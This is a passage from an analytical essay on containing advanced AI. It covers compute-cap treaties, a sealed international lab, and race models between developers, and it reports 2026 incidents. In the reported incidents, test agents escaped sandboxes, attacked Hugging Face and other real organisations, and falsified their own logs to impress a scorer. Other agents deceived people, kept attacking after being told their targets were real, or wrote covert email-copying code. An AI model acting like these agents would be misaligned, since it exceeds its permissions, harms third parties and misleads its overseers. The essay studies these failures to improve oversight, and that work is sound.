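People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a site that inspectors could visit. The United States and China would each have a veto over the treaty's technical body, which could make exceptions for work such as safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars.

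Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the ban, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work. They also mention a cautious, globally monitored AI development project, so their treaty could eventually lead to roughly the arrangement that MAGIC would start with.

| Proposal | Who may build advanced AI | What is illegal elsewhere | How the site is sealed | Who has access | When results may leave |
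|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's Island | Researchers in one secure facility | Building "God-like" AI | Air gap and very strong security | Researchers on the Island | After proof of safety |
| MAGIC | One international institution | Training above 10^24 operations | Air gap, guards and separate teams | Vetted scientists | Narrow tools after checks, general systems later |
| Aguirre's gates | Nobody for now | Exceeding the caps on training or use | No sealed site | Nobody | When people have the knowledge and institutions to build it safely |
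| MIRI's draft | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | Training above 10^24 operations and some research | Inspected data centres for permitted work | American and Chinese inspectors | When the conditions for lifting the ban hold |

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, now puts more weight on prohibition. MAGIC's stated aim was careful stewardship, not absolute prohibition. In 2023 Miotti also drafted a treaty with a worldwide cap on computation, emergency plans and protection for whistleblowers (Miotti, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). By September 2026 he was arguing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only a worldwide ban would remove the threat and that slowing down would not. He welcomed a bill to ban superintelligence that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced that month.

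Other scientists want to seal the sites that already exist. In October 2026, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want developers to air-gap frontier models at first and submit to independent oversight. Their plan is much less ambitious than MAGIC, because companies would keep their laboratories and models, but much easier to start, because a company can disconnect a test site without waiting for an international treaty. It would not limit how capable the models become.

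### Who decides that the ban can end

A sealed institution or a temporary ban needs a rule for when to relax its restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mostly say how a country can leave.

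A good condition would track the real danger and be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. A ten-year limit is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer when it ends. A panel of experts could judge the danger itself, but governments might disagree with the panel about how much risk to accept or which risks matter. Companies would also work hard to meet the letter of any condition. MAGIC requires proof, which is easier to verify than an expert's opinion, but only after people have agreed on what researchers must prove.

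Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. The option to withdraw makes governments more willing to sign, but it also means a ban can collapse within months of a serious dispute.

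### What a limit on computing power can enforce

MAGIC and MIRI's draft both depend on limiting computation, because chips are easier to track than ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, and a few factories make nearly all of them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 fewer than 100 organisations, and perhaps only 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

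They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the limit, to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A limit at that level would now forbid training new models that many companies regard as ordinary. A limit high enough to permit Grok 4 would allow much more powerful systems as training methods improved.

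Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation that a task requires falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it fits under a limit is

t = log(C / L) / log(g)

where C is the computation it requires today and L is the limit. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^25 operations today. If g = 3, it needs less than 10^24 after log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1 years. The ban would then permit exactly the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

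Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports published estimates of g from 3 to 60. The difference matters a great deal:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a 10^25 model to fit under 10^24 | Time for a model on the scale of Grok 4 to fit under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 times (for comparison) | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.5 years |

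The calculation assumes steady progress, but a single invention can bring more than a year's progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about 7. If that computation falls threefold each year, a cut that large takes almost two years.

MAGIC would lower the limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year (g = 3), the limit has to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years to keep blocking the same models. If g = 60, it has to fall that far in just over a year. Inspectors would then have to look for training that 16 H100s can finish in about a week. They could probably monitor a few hundred large data centres, but it would be much harder to monitor every university department and small business with half a million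 dollars of equipment.

Limits on small clusters provide some additional protection. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about 1,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26. But a hundred such clusters, connected without any loss of speed, could perform 10^24 operations in about a week. Today they would lose a good deal of speed, but Barnett notes that companies are publishing research on reducing the loss.

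Models can also become more capable after training if people let them work on each problem for longer, which a limit on training does not restrict. Aguirre's cap on running AI would restrict it, but authorities would then have to monitor everyday use as well as a few enormous training runs.

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that algorithms would otherwise improve until even ordinary computers became dangerous. A narrow ban may be enough if new algorithms depend on large experiments, because the limit on computation would then slow the research too. But if a small team could find a far more efficient method on cheap machines, no limit on chips would work for long. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and researchers understand even past progress so poorly that their estimates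 of g span a twentyfold range.

A limit on computation can provide extra time, probably several years if progress is slow and research restrictions work, but it cannot support a permanent monopoly on its own.

### Secret programmes and stolen copies

Governments might cheat on a worldwide ban, so Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden projects by tracing chip sales, measuring electricity use, interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A country would find it hard to recruit many of the best ones secretly, and MAGIC could make this harder by hiring them itself.

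This method works less well as AI systems take over research from people, because a secret project then needs fewer famous scientists. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deeply distrusting each other, although those inspectors had physical objects to count, as centrifuge inspectors do.

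*A short summary of AI 2040* notes that the longer a pause lasts, the greater the chance that someone secretly develops superintelligence. MAGIC is particularly exposed because it would start with models no more capable than existing ones and expand slowly, so a secret project that took fewer precautions could overtake it. Member states might then press the facility to hurry, which would defeat its purpose.

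Someone evading the rules might not need to train a model, because they could steal one. Barnett estimates that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but that the finished model can run on a few. The files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a stolen one-terabyte model could run on a cluster small enough to escape inspection under MIRI's draft.

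The risk of theft is the strongest reason to prefer a ban to a sealed laboratory. Someone who stole MAGIC's best model would have the finished product, whereas spies who stole the design of an atomic bomb still needed a government to build reactors and factories. An air gap does not stop an employee from carrying a copy out, so MAGIC would have to rely on searches, divided access and trustworthy staff for as long as the model existed.

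Deleting a dangerous model would not fully restore safety either. Developers make many copies during training, and Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The facility could destroy every copy it knew about and still be unable to convince a rival government that none remained.

### One laboratory or several

Having only one laboratory reduces the number of places from which a model can escape. If each site has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 2% with one site and about 18% with ten (1 − 0.98^10). A single site is therefore safer than ten unless it is more than about nine times as likely to leak as each of them.

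But a leak from the only site could be worse than a leak from one of several. If several laboratories have similar models, some can use theirs to help repair damaged computer networks or identify what an escaped model is doing. If MAGIC loses control of the only advanced system, nobody outside has anything comparable. And if MAGIC wrongly concludes that a system is safe, no rival has the access to show the mistake. MAGIC could give a second team a veto over every release, but that team's opinion would add little unless it used different tests and answered to someone else.

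Centralisation may also slow the safety research that justifies the project. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. That seems a sensible compromise, though at the rates in the example it undoes most of the reduction in leaks.

Publishing more of the research would speed it up, but some safety results are dangerous to share. For example, researchers might find a way to get the same ability from a smaller, more understandable network. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that outsiders could apply the same technique to the largest existing networks and make them much more powerful. The facility's discoveries could therefore weaken the limit on computation that protects its monopoly.

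Critics also worry about who would control such an institution. Scher and colleagues answer a similar worry about their own treaty by arguing that the present course is worse, since perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good defence of a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence, but a weaker one of MAGIC, whose directors might one day have the only superintelligence in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues would share the benefits among all members, but receiving a new medicine would not give a country a say in what the facility trains next. They also accept that security may require keeping many members' scientists out of the most advanced research.

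### Publishing the research instead of sealing it

The main rival plan of 2026 would have researchers work in public. In July, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Both countries would declare their computing facilities and pause new training. After long negotiations, companies would resume training under a system called Total Research Transparency, which would require them to publish their algorithms. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the plan would spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

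Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the basic case for openness, that people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop using them. Outside scientists could find mistakes that a single institution missed. Each government could also see more of what the other was doing, which would reduce the pressure to start a secret programme.

One reader of *AI 2040* objected that publication would help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader proposed sharing advanced knowledge only with researchers who had security clearance, and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each run it in secret. Keeping a dangerous discovery from the public still leaves it with people who are often the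 most able to exploit it.

Which plan is safer depends partly on whether new algorithms need large experiments. If they do, publishing them while limiting computation may be fairly safe, and the extra scrutiny is valuable. If they don't, publishing them could quickly make the restrictions ineffective.

Openness also does not settle who makes the decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the bans under Plan A would depend on countries' bargaining power. MIRI's draft explicitly gives the United States and China the final say. MAGIC would probably do the same in practice, because a moratorium would fail if either country stayed out.

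Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that neither government could easily carry out Plan A. An American president would need Congress, the courts and the private owners of data centres to cooperate, and the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and radical transparency. With a sealed institution, China would have to reveal less about its research than under Plan A. But both countries would still have to let foreign inspectors verify that none of their data centres was breaking the moratorium.

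## How isolation and restricted access worked in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that models they were testing had attacked real organisations over the internet. Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, in which an AI agent tries to break into computers the testers have set up. Testers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure its full capabilities, so isolation has to prevent nearly all the harm.

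None of the models was close to superintelligence, so isolating them should have been comparatively easy. The incidents had different causes. Some testers connected a model to the internet by mistake, others did so on purpose, and OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary the company expected to hold.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet, the company's infrastructure, and the other agents. The agents could install software from an internal package server, which had an internet connection for fetching packages.

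The agents used that server to get around both limits. They reached the internet in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They needed only the ordinary permissions for installing software to reach each other, because the server had never kept its users apart. In 1973, Lampson had listed shared storage as a possible leak.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

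METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. A container may therefore have to hold a system that is only trying to do well on a test and has no interest in freedom.

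Some agents also falsified parts of their own records because they thought the scorer would read them. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Overseers who rely on such records need a second record that the agents cannot alter.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package server | A team noticed unauthorised access around this time, but the leaders who later handled the July incident did not know how serious it was |
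| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were using the server to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | Staff took the server offline, fixed the known problems and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | No alert until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible |
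| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

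One team had seen the agents' messages, but the people who needed to know about them did not learn what they meant. The delays had little to do with people being unable to follow the agents' reasoning, and a less capable system could have benefited from the same poor communication.

To repair the flaws, OpenAI removed shared credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and restricted what agents could request from the server, but agents found a new route to the internet one day after the tests resumed. Repairing flaws one at a time looks like a poor way to contain agents that find new ones so quickly, and a more capable system would probably find them faster.

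On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that agents had taken over a big part of the company's computing infrastructure. Containment had failed, but OpenAI could still stop the tests and rebuild the cluster, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. A system that was trying to survive might have used the same access to make shutting it down harder.

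### Tests that people connected by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

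The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic began a review on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. The models found no complex flaws and used only basic, well-known methods, so these cases are stronger evidence of poor configuration and monitoring than of a model's superior ability.

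Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to the break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A random spot check of 3,000 runs would have had about an 88% chance of missing all six, even if each run was examined perfectly. Anthropic needed either to check every run or, better, to confirm before starting that the machines had no connection.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then convinced itself otherwise and released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic says newer models may be improving, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish this.

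If a model is told that everything it can reach is simulated, it may be less careful with any real systems it reaches. Here the models mistook real systems for parts of a test, which is the reverse of the problem with models that recognise when they are being tested.

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. According to Hindustan Times, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. A model's decision to stop is of little use if the software around it does not let it stop.

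The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers similar incidents at two other developers. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Irregular and hacked another company. In September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular.

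The same contractor, Irregular, ran tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, so their isolation failures should not be counted as three independent examples. Irregular has said that Meta's case involved the test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Sharing a contractor is itself a weakness, because one misunderstanding there can expose several developers' models to the internet.

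### Agents that had permission to use the internet

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a skilled human attacker could do. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

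Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs (3%). These rates are rough guides at best. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and materials that earlier agents had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

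In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents caused any real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance. In October, Anthropic reported that it was very hard to get Mythos 5 to abandon the attack once it had begun, even when the company told the model that it was dealing with real people.

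AISI's sandbox separated the agents from its other systems, and Scientific American notes that the agents did not break out of it. This is only weak evidence that the sandbox was strong, because AISI reports that no agent tried to escape. The institute mistakenly assumed that agents with internet access would use it only for the task. It admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

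The three main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Intended boundary | Was the system isolated? | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No internet access and no contact between agents | Partly, until agents defeated the boundary through a shared server | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 55 days from the first unauthorised internet access through the server to the link with Hugging Face |
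| Anthropic | No internet access | No, because of a misconfiguration | Anthropic, in a later review | About three months for the earliest incidents |
| AISI | Separation from AISI's other systems | Not from the internet, by choice | AISI's security team | Up to three days |

All three organisations acted fairly quickly once they recognised the problem. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, and Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the first day of its review. Detection was much slower. Agents can do a lot in three days, so monitoring that can block actions as they happen would protect outsiders far better than a fast response to a late alert. None of the three had adequate monitoring of this kind on the tests that went wrong.

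In a similar incident in October, about 40 agents in an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account. The researchers had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Epoch noticed the activity. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

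The copy gave the agents a different target, but they could still reach the original. If the account is right, this is discouraging, because by October anyone running such an experiment could have read about the summer's incidents.

Other agents misbehaved in ordinary training and testing. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was practising tasks on random web pages. The police site marked the tip as spam. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. Neither agent escaped from isolation, so these cases are better evidence of how the models behave than of how well isolation works.

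### Giving a dangerous model to selected users

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It formed Project Glasswing, a group of technology and security companies that would use the model to find and fix flaws.

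Mythos 5 was also available only by invitation through Glasswing, for defensive security work. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it lacks the safety classifiers that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, the related model it offers to everyone. Without those classifiers, Anthropic relies more on having chosen its partners well. It launched Mythos 5.1 on the same terms in September, alongside Fable 5.1.

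OpenAI restricts access to certain abilities within one model instead of offering two separately named models. It released GPT-6 Astra widely, and customers can use it for mathematics, programming and most other work, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Only a small group of testers can initially use the model's full cyber abilities, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

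Vetting users does little to control what a model does on its own initiative. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test without being asked to deceive anyone. AISI notes that its test conditions do not reflect commercial use, so Glasswing members should not expect the same rate of unsanctioned actions, but they still need their own limits on what the model can access.

A list of approved users can also fail. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* reports that a journalist, not Anthropic, uncovered a breach involving Mythos. The account is thin, but if it is accurate, Anthropic had trouble knowing who was using the model, which is what restricted release depends on most. The article also reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer said Mythos had found hundreds of bugs in Firefox. A fully isolated model could find bugs too, but someone would have to bring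 the code in and take the results out.

Restrictions can also keep out people who would make a model safer. AISI had caught Mythos 5 deceiving people. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not let AISI test its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that in June the United States had temporarily barred most foreign use of Mythos 5 and even of Fable 5.

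Anthropic did give a different evaluator access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received access in October broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This is much better than no outside scrutiny, although Anthropic chose the evaluator.

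Restricted use can reveal behaviour that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's staff had started using the model under monitoring. The institute argues that control should rest mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring, with tests before release as one part of it. This is a good argument for expanding access slowly. But a staged release can give such a warning only once the model is acting in the company's own systems or outside the laboratory, and by then a sufficiently capable model might have done serious harm.

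Any protection from restricted release is also temporary. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable cyber abilities soon. So restricting access mostly gives defenders a head start, which is valuable if they use it to repair their systems.

### How far the failures count against isolation

The record suggests that today's practices are unlikely to contain a superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to isolate much weaker systems, despite having money, skilled staff and strong reasons to avoid attacking other companies. Their mistakes were ordinary, such as not checking a connection or not passing on a warning. A superintelligence could exploit the same mistakes and would probably find others that current models cannot.

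It is harder to say how common such failures are. In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations. Successful containment rarely makes the news, so isolation looks less reliable than it is. But Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months, and others may remain undiscovered. In the summer, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make a pattern more likely, but several share a contractor and most come from the same kind of test.

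The incidents are much weaker evidence that good isolation must fail, because neither tested whether a model could break out of it. AISI's agents had permission to be online, and Anthropic's models used a connection that should not have existed. Physically disconnecting the machines would have prevented both incidents.

OpenAI's case is the best evidence for pessimists about isolation, because its agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in the software between them and the internet. But the company's design left that route open, and staff could have closed it by loading the approved packages onto a server with no outside connection. The agents could still have exchanged messages and attacked OpenAI's other machines on the same network, so a disconnected site would also need internal barriers.

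OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several independent controls. Its package server supplied software, carried the agents' messages and gave them a way out, so a few flaws in one product undermined several protections at once. After the incident, OpenAI removed the server from that research environment and initially blocked all outgoing network traffic.

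None of these incidents involved the kind of machine that Hogarth and the MAGIC proposal describe, which has no path to the outside. OpenAI and AISI left a path open because their agents needed outside software to do the work, and operators of a fully isolated site would face the same pressure.

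## Whether those who hold a contained system would keep it contained

A sealed system stays sealed only as long as its owner wants it to. Even if the walls hold, the owner may decide to open the door, and the reasons to do so may grow over time:

1. A contained system becomes more valuable as it becomes more capable.
2. Its holder receives much of the gain from using it more freely.
3. The holder bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong.
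4. Rivals may soon have a similar system, so waiting reduces the gain from using it first.
5. So the pressure to relax containment grows as the system becomes more capable, which is also when a failure would do the most harm.

Premise 3 holds partly because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a company of that size used a sealed model more freely, with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $200 billion. The owners' expected loss would be at most 1% of $1.25 trillion, or $12.5 billion, so they would expect to profit from any use that earned them more than that.

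The premise is weaker for catastrophes that would kill everyone, since executives would die too. But they might still give little weight to other people's lives when deciding whether the gain was worth the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons why developers race: they discount the future, other people bear part of the risk, and each wants to win the contest. The distinction matters for choosing remedies, because merging all the developers into one would end the contest, but the single developer would still impose risks on everyone else.

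### A race between two developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the contest mathematically. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

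A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds. If e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.9, developer B has 0.6, both know these numbers, and e = 1. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which B can beat with any safety level below 0.7. Losing is worth 0 to B, while winning with a safety level just under 0.7 is worth almost 0.7, so B cuts its precautions and A loses.

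A responds by cutting its own precautions, B cuts further, and the process continues until A's safety level is 0.3. B would then have to abandon all precautions to catch up, and winning a certain disaster is worth no more to B than losing. A wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster. The general result is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where s is the leader's safety level and Δ is its lead in capability.

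| A's lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

A leader can be cautious if it is far ahead or if losing would not matter much to the loser. Sharing the prize makes losing matter less, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study promises to share. If the winning developer had to give the other a third of the prize, the loser would get half as much as the winner. In the example, this has the same effect as reducing e from 1 to 0.5, which lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

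More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If µ = 1, e = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Information about capabilities also increases the danger. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader takes more risks when it can see that its rival is close.

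The model covers a single race with one winner, and nobody in it learns from small accidents. Real developers compete repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high risk of shared disaster rules out perpetual racing between two firms, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy can therefore reduce the danger in a single race but prevent an agreement when firms race repeatedly. AI developers release new systems every few months, so the repeated case is probably closer to their situation.

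*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models cooperation under shared risk. It assumes that a company's internal capabilities bring profits and risk only after a delay, when the company deploys them. That simplification now looks doubtful, because unreleased models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the reason as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

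OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both policies follow the logic of the race model. But every developer can use the same argument, so a single careless company could lead the whole industry to loosen restrictions. The example of A and B also gives a reason to doubt that keeping the careful developer in front always helps. If A had kept all its precautions and lost, B would have won with about a 30% chance of disaster, instead of A winning with a 70% chance of disaster.

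Anthropic has tried to address part of this problem with commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If every leading developer made such commitments, none would have to be cautious alone. But they would need a way to check one another, because rivals have little reason to trust each other's promises.

How long a developer can keep a system contained also depends on how far behind other developers are. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds, a company that seals its best model for a year will spend the last eight months protecting the public from abilities already available elsewhere. Its managers would have an increasingly good argument for ending the containment, even if the model was as dangerous as before.

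### Models that nobody outside can use

A company can keep a model from the public and still gain a great deal from using it internally. Anthropic reported in September that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact share is uncertain.

METR studied the effect inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

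Much of this help came from models that Anthropic had not released. On average, staff who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Chan and Huamani add in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

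A model that helps design its successor affects everyone who uses that successor, even if the original is never released. Withholding the model from the public therefore does not contain it. Its holder also has a reason to build powerful systems it does not plan to sell, because each one can help it build the next one sooner.

Anthropic considers its policy's threshold for this kind of research met if it observes or expects AI to help double the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to its investor prospectus that it had met the doubling threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner,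 2026) quotes the company as basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company's plan at that point includes stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports that outsiders review. These precautions are useful, but Anthropic could follow all of them and still use its best models to build better ones.

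### What the pauses cost

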